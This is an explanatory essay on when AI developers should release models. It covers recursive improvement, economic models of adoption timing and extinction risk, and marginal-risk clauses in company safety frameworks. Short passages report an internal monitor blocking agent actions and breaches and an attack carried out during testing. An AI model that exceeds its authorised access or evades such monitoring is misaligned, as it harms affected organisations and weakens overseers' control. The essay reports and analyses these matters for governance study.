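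The average could also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose by only 10% over the first eight points, then reached four times its starting level over the last eight. The recent gain would be more than 17% a point, above the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the coauthors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

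An acceleration might also be temporary or narrow. If AI improves one part of training and people have to improve another, the slower part eventually limits overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues think fast progress is more likely in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. That is only partly reassuring, because finding flaws in software is similar to the work that would speed up first.

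Premise 5 requires much less than a self-sustaining loop. If the product is 0.6, one improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. The total, including the first improvement, eventually comes to 2.5 times the first, so the successor still arrives sooner.

However, a company can use a model in this way without releasing it. Anthropic uses its Model 2 heavily in-house for coding, agentic work and generating data, and has no plans to release it, Axios reported. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in early July and about $600 by late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, that model was speeding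 up research more than a month before its release.

This channel therefore operates mostly through internal deployment. Release strengthens it by funding more computation and by giving other companies a better research tool. The second effect could matter a great deal. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that when organisations share improvements, progress across the field can amplify itself even if no single organisation's progress does. For example, suppose that each unit of improvement at any of three companies leads to 0.6 units of further improvement at that company and 0.25 at each of the other two. The total is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 at which progress amplifies itself. This is only a theoretical possibility until someone measures how much a rival gains from access to a released model.

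### Learning from real use

OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, releasing a series of gradually more capable models instead of developing a very powerful one in private and releasing it all at once. Its testers can't foresee everything people will do with a model, so public use reveals faults that the company can fix in the next one. OpenAI also argues that people and governments understand a technology better once they have used it, and that they should get the chance to adjust while the stakes are still fairly low. In 2023 it acknowledged that the balance between the benefits and risks of releasing models could shift, for instance if releases accelerated an unsafe race.

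Large numbers of users are particularly good at finding rare faults. If a fault appears once in a million uses, a trial with 100,000 uses has less than a 10% chance of revealing it, while ten million uses would reveal it about ten times. The public also includes people who try to misuse the model, and a company's own staff can only imitate them.

Developers learned many of their hardest lessons of 2026 without releasing a system. Anthropic's breaches of outside organisations and the attack on Hugging Face both happened during testing. Internal use also produces a lot of evidence. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their more than one billion decisions that month, or over 20,000 actions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people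 saw about 50 of them. Anthropic may be limited more by how many people can review the evidence than by how much evidence it has.

Real-world use of one AI system probably lowers the risks from its successor, most clearly those from misuse and very rare faults. There is weaker evidence that developers need a public release to discover dangerous behaviour in their agents.

### Time to adapt

A dangerous capability usually appears first in one company's best model and later spreads to cheaper models and less careful owners. The time in between is an adaptation period, in which institutions can write rules and defenders can fix weaknesses. Its length depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models.

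Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, measure from a slightly later point, when a developer tells a government about the capability. They argue that society's ability to limit the harm depends on how long after that the capability spreads to malicious or irresponsible people. When they wrote, the American and British government institutes tested models only before external deployment and had no way to track models that companies used internally. If a company kept a capability secret, the adaptation period could therefore pass before anyone outside knew it had started.

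For example, a capability might appear in January and be expected to spread widely by the following January. If the company keeps quiet until September, governments get four months' warning. If it releases the model in February and the release causes the capability to spread widely by August instead, they get six. If it tells governments in February but doesn't release the model, they get eleven. On these invented dates, release gives governments more warning than secrecy, and disclosure without release gives them the most.

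But defenders may need the model itself. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of its Project Glasswing. Patching them then became the limiting step in defence. If defenders could patch 500 a week, they would need 20 weeks to patch 10,000, and if attackers got a similar model after 12 weeks, 4,000 would still be unpatched. A developer can lengthen defenders' head start by giving them access before everyone else, or by offering the public a restricted version. Anthropic did the latter on 1 September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1, the general-use version of its newest model, which has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

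Software is a favourable case for adaptation because people can sometimes fix it within days. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend would take more than two years to prepare. If the length of task that models can do keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years. Clymer and colleagues also point out that spreading a capability can strengthen defences as well as increase misuse, and they are unsure which effect is larger for the various catastrophic risks. Time to adapt clearly reduces risk if people use it, but there is good evidence that releasing a system creates more of that time only for some kinds of cybersecurity.

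### Income for safety work

Revenue from releasing one system can pay for research on making its successor safe. Anthropic put about 6% of its AI research and development compute into safety work in a sample week in July 2026. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%.

If new money is divided in the same way as the old, every unit of compute for safety comes with about 16 units for other research. This channel then lowers overall risk only if the one unit reduces danger more than the 16 increase it. That is more plausible than the ratio suggests. Anthropic notes that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model, so the 6% share of compute probably understates its safety effort. A company could also divide new income differently from old, although outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

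Present models can do some safety research. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The result is promising evidence that better models can speed up work on safeguards, but a company can get that benefit by using the models internally, without releasing them.

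### Learning against lost time

Studying a model's faults, writing rules and building safeguards all take time, and release can shorten the time available. Let *t* be the number of months until the successor arrives if the company holds the present model back, and *t*′ the number if it releases it. Let *k* be the factor by which the release speeds up protective work. More protective work gets done with the release only if

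*k* × *t*′ > *t*.

If releasing the present system brings its successor forward from 12 months away to 10, protective work has to go 20% faster to get the same amount done before the successor arrives. If the release brings the successor forward to six months, the work has to go twice as fast. Economists have formal models for choosing when to adopt an improving technology, but in this case the timing of the improvement depends partly on when the present system is released.

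Some protective work also can't be hurried. A legislature that needs 11 months to pass a law can do so before a successor system arrives in 12 months, but not before one arrives in 10, however much it has learned from the earlier release.

A supporter of iterative deployment can reply that the successor would arrive almost as soon even if the company held the current model back. Investors pay for most of the computation, and staff can use the unreleased model in their research. If holding a model back delays the successor by only a week, then *t*′ is nearly equal to *t*, and the company has given up the public's experience with the model for very little delay. The use of unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI makes this reply stronger than it was a few years ago. The reply is weaker for a company that needs sales, or successful launches, to raise money for its next training run.

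### One release, two outcomes

Suppose a company's new model would bring everyday benefits worth $40 billion, net of ordinary harms, and would cause no catastrophe itself. Its successor is due in 12 months. A catastrophe caused by the successor would kill 100 million people, which comes to $100 trillion at $1 million a life. The probability of that catastrophe is 4% with no protective work, and it halves with every six months' worth of work at the present rate. If the company holds the model back, the probability falls to 1% by the time the successor arrives.

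If the release brings the successor forward to 10 months and protective work goes 30% faster because of what people learn, they complete 13 months' worth of work in that time. The probability falls to about 0.89%, the expected loss falls by about $109 billion, and the release has a net benefit of about $149 billion. If the work goes only 10% faster, they complete 11 months' worth. The probability is then about 1.12%, the expected loss rises by about $122 billion, and the release has a net loss of $82 billion.

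The two cases have the same model, users and everyday benefits. The release is worthwhile if protective work speeds up by at least 17%, but it makes the successor safer only if the speedup exceeds 20%. Between those figures, the everyday benefits outweigh a small increase in the successor's risk.

The company could also release the model only to defenders and outside testers, instead of releasing it to everyone or holding it back completely. This might bring in just $5 billion of everyday benefit and speed up protective work by 10%. It would also earn less money and give rivals less to react to, so the successor might arrive after 11.5 months. People would then complete about 12.7 months' worth of protective work, and the limited release would be worth about $77 billion.

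## How growth in capability changes the best time to adopt

A developer that doesn't release a system now can still release it later. Economists have built several models of when to adopt a technology that is useful but might prove disastrous. The models reach different conclusions about whether faster progress is a reason to wait, mostly because they make different assumptions about where the danger comes from and what people learn in the meantime.

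### A two-period example

Suppose a present system brings 10 units of benefit in each period that people use it. A company can release it in the first period or wait until the second, and the system's successor arrives in the second period either way. A safe successor brings 100 units of benefit and an unsafe one does 900 units of harm, a difference of 1,000. If the company waits, the successor has a 2% chance of being unsafe.

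Waiting brings 10 units from the present system and an expected 80 from the successor, for a total of 90. Releasing at once brings 20 units from the present system, so if the release has no effect on the successor, the total is 100 and the company should release at once. The table shows what happens if the release makes an unsafe successor more likely.

| Chance of an unsafe successor after early release | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting |
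|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 90 |
| 2.5% | 95 | 90 |
| 3% | 90 | 90 |
| 4% | 80 | 90 |
| 7% | 50 | 90 |

The switching point is 3%, one percentage point above the chance if the company waits. It follows from the earlier rule, *N* > Δ*p* × *L*, where *N* is 10 units and *L* is the difference of 1,000.

If the successor is twice as capable and its possible gain and loss both double, *L* rises to 2,000 and the acceptable increase falls to half a percentage point. Growth in capability favours waiting in this case because it increases the possible gain and loss from the successor without making the present system more useful.

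An early release might also give people some of the successor's benefits sooner. If those earlier benefits are worth 25 units, the company should release unless the chance rises by more than 3.5 points (35 ÷ 1,000). With the successor that is twice as capable, they are worth 50 units and the limit on the rise is 3 points (60 ÷ 2,000). The limit never falls below 2.5 points, however capable the successor becomes. The case for waiting depends on how much people would gain from having the successor early, as well as on how dangerous it might be.

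### What people learn by waiting

The example assumes that nobody learns anything in the first period. Suppose instead that the release has no effect on the 2% chance, but waiting leaves time for tests that the company would otherwise skip, and the company abandons any successor that fails. Each unsafe successor the tests catch saves 900 units. If they catch a share *d* of unsafe successors, waiting gains 2% × 900 × *d*, or 18*d*, and loses 10 units of benefit. Waiting is worthwhile only if the tests catch more than about 56% of unsafe successors. If the chance of an unsafe successor were 10%, the tests would have to catch only about 11%.

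The company would gain nothing by waiting if it could run the same tests while people used the present system. If only public use could reveal the fault, the company would lose both the system's benefits and the information by waiting. Waiting therefore helps the company learn only when it can get the information without releasing the system.

### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

In the best-known model of this kind, information arrives simply because time passes. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows whether the disaster will come,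 but each year without one makes it less likely.

A sector should switch when its immediate gain in output exceeds

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × *V*.

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would strike if one does, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. *V* is the present value of what the sector would lose in that case, including the output it could have had from the old technology.

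Faster growth raises the immediate gain, but it can raise *V* by much more. At the 4% annual discount rate that Acemoglu and Lensman use, a permanent loss that starts at one unit a year has a present value of 71 units if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 units if it grows by 3.8% a year. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less.

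In their numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year and there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. If it happened, half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back to the old one, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

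Faster growth doesn't delay adoption in every sector, however. With these figures, the formula implies that the least dangerous sectors should switch to the faster technology after about 9 years and to the slower one after about 18, because they have more to gain from the faster one. The most dangerous sectors should wait longer when growth is faster.

The result holds only if the damage exceeds the output of the sector that suffers it. When damage is smaller, faster growth calls for more adoption. The abstract of the 2023 working paper by Acemoglu and Lensman did not mention this condition, but the published version says that damages must be large. For AI, this condition makes the result relevant to catastrophes but much less relevant to bad advice or faulty code.

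Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same rate no matter how few sectors adopt the technology. In their model, after 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one falls from 20% to about 8%, even if hardly anyone has used the technology. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk, but leave both possibilities to future work. They also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

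They treat quiet years much as the continuity argument does, counting a good record for today's technology as evidence about far more capable versions of it. If a successor can have dangers that its predecessors lacked, each new generation should push *μ* back up, and adoption should be slower than the formula recommends.

Trying to slow adoption can itself do harm. Gans (2024), who also studies the best rate of AI adoption when harms are uncertain, cites research finding that patenting in medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. This evidence concerns legal uncertainty in another industry, but a government could create similar uncertainty by announcing a delay without saying what would end it.

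### How much risk faster growth is worth

The next model leaves out learning and asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for getting richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that an advanced AI raises consumption by a proportion *g* each year and has a probability *δ* each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it. It should continue as long as

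*v* < *g* / *δ*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

In the United States, a typical value for a year of life is about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so *v* is roughly 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% annual risk, *g*/*δ* is 10. Society should then run it until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already below *v*, so society should never start.

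How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being whether they are rich or poor. At 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. These are Jones's results for a 1% annual risk:

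| Risk aversion | Years of use | Final consumption, relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

In this model, growth in capability is a reason to stop only if the danger grows faster than the benefit. Suppose a successor doubles both *g* and *δ*. The ratio *g*/*δ* doesn't change, so society should stop at the same level of consumption, which it reaches in half the time and at the same total risk. If the successor doubles *g* but quadruples *δ*, the ratio falls to 5 and society should not use it at all.

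Jones then considers a single, immediate risk of extinction in exchange for permanently faster growth. With a risk aversion of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and at most 7.1% even for infinite consumption. If AI brings 10% growth and also halves the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because lives saved by better medicine directly offset lives lost to extinction. With a risk aversion of 3, the three figures are 1.9%, 2.6% and 26.5%, in the same order.

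*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model where the risk of extinction rises with consumption. When risk aversion is above 1, a planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates far more risk, and more still when growth is faster.

Jones's tables show that people who agree about the danger and benefits of AI can still disagree about adopting it, because they value extra wealth differently. The tables can't show whether to build any particular system, because the annual risks in them are, in Jones's words, "completely made up". Jones leaves out safety research, and he acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can't be reduced any further. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject.

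### The cost of waiting in lives

If AI could greatly reduce ordinary deaths, delaying it would mean that people die who could have been saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means counting what happens to people already alive. He argues that on this view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

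In a simplified example, each person has a 1% chance of dying in a given year, and a safe superintelligence would end such deaths. Launching it today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Waiting another year improves a person's chance of survival as long as the risk is above about 9%, so the best launch date is eight years away. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate first, the best launch date would be 14 years away. Someone who cared only about avoiding extinction would wait as long as safety work kept lowering the risk.

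In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). A pause at that point is more useful if safety research goes faster once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. But the developer then has to stop just when it has the most to gain from continuing. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a late pause as possibly sensible but risky (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

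This plan is hard to reconcile with the case for holding back the present system, because a developer that moves quickly at first would probably release more and earn more. The disagreement is partly about whose lives count. Bostrom explained when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online that he had set aside an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, and that a complete answer would need to consider other factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

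### Why acceleration might lower the total risk

Even someone who cares only about the survival of civilisation might prefer faster progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make this case by distinguishing state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from technology that already exists, such as nuclear weapons, and accumulates for as long as the dangerous situation lasts. Transition risk comes from developing new technology.

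For state risk, the total over any stage of technology is roughly

yearly risk × years spent at that stage.

If a stage of technology carries a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe and lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 2.5%. If technology stayed at that stage forever, a catastrophe would eventually become almost certain.

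Moving faster helps only if a safer stage lies ahead, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that good policy can create one. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose from extinction, so a government acting on their preferences spends more on safety. Risk rises and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In their simulation, the yearly risk today is 0.1% and civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

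The conclusion can reverse if safety policy doesn't respond. In one of the paper's examples, safeguards improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of how fast technology grows. At the starting level of risk the paper uses, the chance of long-run survival is about 14% if technology grows roughly with the square root of time, and zero if it grows roughly with time to the power of 1.5. This is premise 4 in mathematical form, since the danger comes from capability outgrowing the safeguards.

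The case for speed is weaker for transition risk. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*. Doubling the speed halves the time it takes to develop a given set of technologies, so the total risk is multiplied by 2^(*ζ* − 1). If *ζ* is 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk, but if *ζ* is 2, doubling the speed doubles it.

When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed can lie somewhere in between. Suppose existing technology poses a yearly risk of 0.1%, and progress at a speed of *s* steps a year adds 0.4% × *s*². The risk for each step, in percentage points, is then

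0.1 / *s* + 0.4 × *s*.

The risk is 0.5 at one step a year, 0.4 at half a step, and 0.5 again at a quarter of a step, so slowing down reduces the risk only up to a point. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a later version of their paper that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

That conclusion is about technology in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that everything speeds up together, including the technologies that reduce risk, and they note that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens might work better than speeding up or slowing down all research. A release that speeds up AI but not laws and defences is closer to their example with the fixed timetable.

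### Waiting with a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan applies the same distinction to a single AI company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe but also limit delay, because a rival will eventually catch up. At full speed, the company would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. The regulator can allow 12 more months.

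Without new safeguards, the risk by the end would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. Even with all the company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the company can't meet both limits.

Gan's main proposal is for the company to do safety research first and then follow its original development schedule. Computing power quadruples each year in his scenario, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half. It can keep spending much of the rest on safety. At the lowest research productivity at which this plan works, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years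 of AI services.

The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces risk. Gan's percentages are therefore much less certain than his point about productivity. A year's delay can be very valuable or almost useless, depending on a number the regulator doesn't know when it writes the rule.

### Adding competition

Most of these models describe the best choice for a single decision-maker acting on everyone's behalf. Gan includes a rival only as a deadline. Acemoglu and Lensman consider private firms, which adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. In the two-period example, a company that received all of the present system's benefit but faced only a tenth of the stakes in the successor would release the present system as long as this raised the chance of an unsafe successor by less than 10 percentage points,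 while the limit for society is one point.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector for the damage its firms ignore. If that is impractical, a government could allow the technology in sectors where it can do little harm and forbid it elsewhere until the risk is low enough.

Jones's rule gives a similar result. At an annual risk of 2%, society should not run an AI that brings growth of 10%. A country that expected 20% growth for itself would have a ratio of growth to risk of 10, so it would go ahead. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that even selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole. Sharing safety techniques with them could therefore backfire by making a gamble safe enough for them to take.

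Rivalry is a particular problem for Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, in which governments spend more on safety as people get richer. One participant in a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology at any level of wealth. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) likewise conclude that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technology. If competition keeps safety spending low, acceleration can raise the total risk instead of lowering it.

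Competition can also reverse the case for waiting. If the company's release in the two-period example would raise the chance of an unsafe successor from 2% to 4%, releasing is worth 80 units and waiting is worth 90. But a less careful rival might release a similar system if the company waits. The rival's system would bring the same everyday benefits but raise the chance to 6%, for a total of 60 units. If the probability of that release is *r*, waiting is worth 90 − 30*r*, so releasing is the better choice when *r* is above one third.

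That holds only if the company's release would prevent the rival's. If the rival is equally likely to release its system whether or not the company does, and the chance of an unsafe successor is 6% whenever the rival releases, then releasing is worth 80 − 20*r*. Waiting is better for every value of *r* below 1.

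## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A company that expects a rival to release a similar model anyway may conclude that its own release would add little danger. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, rather than absolute risk, which is the total risk, whoever causes it. Companies increasingly focus on marginal risk when they assess their models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. The same model can look almost harmless or very dangerous, depending on the baseline.

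### One model and four baselines

The calculation itself is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk at the baseline.

Suppose a criminal group has an 8% chance of carrying out a certain attack with a company's new model. The table uses invented figures to show how much of that risk the model adds under four baselines.

| Baseline | Chance of success at the baseline | Added by the new model |
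|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 7 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 1.5% | 6.5 points |
| The developer's previous model | 5% | 3 points |
| The best rival model | 7% | 1 point |

A company that accepts at most 2 points of added risk can release the model only under the last baseline. The absolute risk is 8% in every row.

Comparing a model with no AI at all measures everything AI has contributed, including the contribution of older models. The laboratory trial in which some novices had only the internet came close to this baseline, but the baseline gets harder to use as AI spreads into search engines and ordinary software. Using a fixed past year as the baseline keeps the standard constant while models improve. The developer's previous model is the easiest comparison, because the company has both models and can give them the same tests. Comparing a model with rivals' models shows whether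 attackers already have a good alternative.

Comparisons are popular partly because absolute risk is hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an organisation wants to replace an existing process with AI. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluators often lack correct answers for scoring either system, because outcomes arrive late or can't be known. Evaluators may still be able to compare the two systems directly, but people sometimes consider the old process safe only by convention, and a new system that matches it can have the same unmeasured faults.

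Two of the baselines change every time somebody releases a model. If the company in the table releases its model, the baseline for the successor becomes 8%. A successor that raises the chance of success to 10% then adds only 2 points, although it adds 9 points compared with no AI. Releasing the present system therefore makes the successor look safer without changing the successor.

### The case for marginal analysis

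The rule for a worthwhile release, *N* > Δ*p* × *L*, is already marginal, because Δ*p* is only the risk that the release adds. A company deciding about one model can't choose the total probability, so it makes sense to ask what its own decision would change.

This way of thinking became more common in AI partly through the debate over open-weight models. According to Ziosi and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, offered an initial framework for assessing how much risk open models add to that from closed models and sources other than AI. This comparison matters because a model's ability to explain something dangerous doesn't show that publishing the model is dangerous. If a textbook explains it equally well, withholding the weights protects hardly anyone and deprives researchers of a model they could study and adapt.

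Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, make the comparison part of a release procedure. For an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, they recommend the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring. They recommend standard tests for a model at about the same level and lighter measures for one well below it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights and so stands to gain from lighter measures. But the framework is strict in other ways, as it tells developers to test what a skilled attacker could do after removing the safeguards and to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

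Marginal analysis can also justify weaker safeguards on a closed model. Suppose a company's filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons but also blocks 10,000 legitimate biology questions a month. If every would-be attacker uses an equally capable open model instead, the filter prevents no attacks and still keeps biologists from getting answers, so removing it would be reasonable.

For this reasoning to work, the baseline must be what would happen if the company did nothing, and a rival's current model is only part of that. If the release speeds up the rival or funds a more dangerous successor, those effects belong in the company's marginal risk too. A company can correctly find that its model adds 1 point to the risk of an attack this year and still miss the larger effect in premise 5, which most comparisons with rivals' models leave out.

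### What company policies say about rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's) refer, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to rivals' models. Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon's wording is vaguer and might not cover other models.

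Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model is "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". On a literal reading, if two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would be critical, because each company could say that the scenario would occur without its own model. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

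Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but it may still relax security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. This is sensible for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download a comparable one. The European Union's Code of Practice appears to allow such comparisons with open models when a company decides how well to protect its weights. It is less clear whether the Code allows them for other safety measures.

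OpenAI and Anthropic have the most detailed clauses. Some of the conditions on Anthropic's 2025 clause appear in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival does | Develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
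| What the company may do | Adjust its own safeguards | Lower its own safeguards |
| Reason | The rival's model limits how far OpenAI's safeguards can reduce risk | The added risk from Anthropic would be small |
| Limits | Rigorous confirmation, no meaningful increase in overall risk, and stronger safeguards than the rival's | Stronger safeguards than the rival's |
| Openness | Announces the change and shares information to support it | Acknowledges the overall risk from AI and presses the US government to act |

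The promise to stay more protective than the rival is weak on its own. Suppose every company blocks 99% of dangerous requests until one drops to 80%. Another company could drop to 81% and keep the promise, but the share of dangerous requests getting through its filter would rise from 1% to 19%. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully is much stricter, though how strict depends on what OpenAI considers meaningful.

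### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a much narrower exception. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting government authorities. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, made other developers' conduct part of the policy's basic design. The earlier policy promised to reduce the absolute risk from Anthropic's models to acceptable levels, whatever others did. Anthropic now thinks that if a careful developer paused alone, the world could become less safe because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it says this situation has not yet arisen. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and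 doesn't promise to follow those recommendations alone.

The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the 2025 policy, the company could lower its safeguards only if it had reason to think a rival lacked equivalent ones. Under the current policy, it commits to following the industry recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. When it is unsure, the stricter standard therefore no longer applies by default, and only the company's own plans remain. Those plans are still substantial, and Anthropic expects to meet some of the industry recommendations anyway.

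Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky, who helped defend the change, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The October 2024 competitor clause fits Karnofsky's account better than the 2023 emergency exception does. Someone who relied on the first version had good reason to expect more than the third provides, even if Anthropic never gave up the right to change the policy.

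In exchange, Anthropic has accepted new duties to explain itself. In its risk reports, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and say when that risk is significant, even if the model adds little to what rivals' models already do. If Anthropic decides that the industry-wide risk is high and uses marginal risk as part of its case for going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the report.

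GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the combination of overall and marginal risk assessments as a way for Anthropic to signal that risk across the industry has become too high. That signal would be valuable, because a company that reports only its own small addition to the risk leaves out the information a regulator most needs. But Anthropic decides whether the industry-wide risk is high, and so whether the extra duties apply.

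### Judging a rival's model

Williams and colleagues set out three steps a company must complete before it can safely lower its safeguards to match a rival's. It must establish that the rival's model has passed the relevant capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are actually weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. If the company has an 80% chance of judging each correctly, and the errors are independent, it has only about a 51% chance of getting all three right.

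Companies have trouble assessing even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them, despite having full access to the model. A company assessing a rival's model may have access only to published test scores, which can exaggerate the model's abilities or come from tests that aren't comparable.

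Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Rivals may keep some of them secret, and a model's answers don't reveal everything its developer does to prevent misuse. Companies also have an incentive to rate their own safeguards above their rivals'. They can sometimes test rivals' models, though. OpenAI and Anthropic have collaborated on evaluations, and anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model directly. The comparison is therefore most reliable for open-weight models and least reliable for closed models whose developers share little.

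Even perfect information about the rival might not be enough to justify the last step. Suppose 100 groups attempt an attack each year, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success with an unprotected model and a 1% chance with a protected one. If 40 groups know about the rival's unprotected model and can use it, while the other 60 use the company's protected model, the expected number of successes is 2.6. If the company removes its protections, that number rises to 5, even though the two models are equally capable, because the other 60 groups are now using an unprotected model too.

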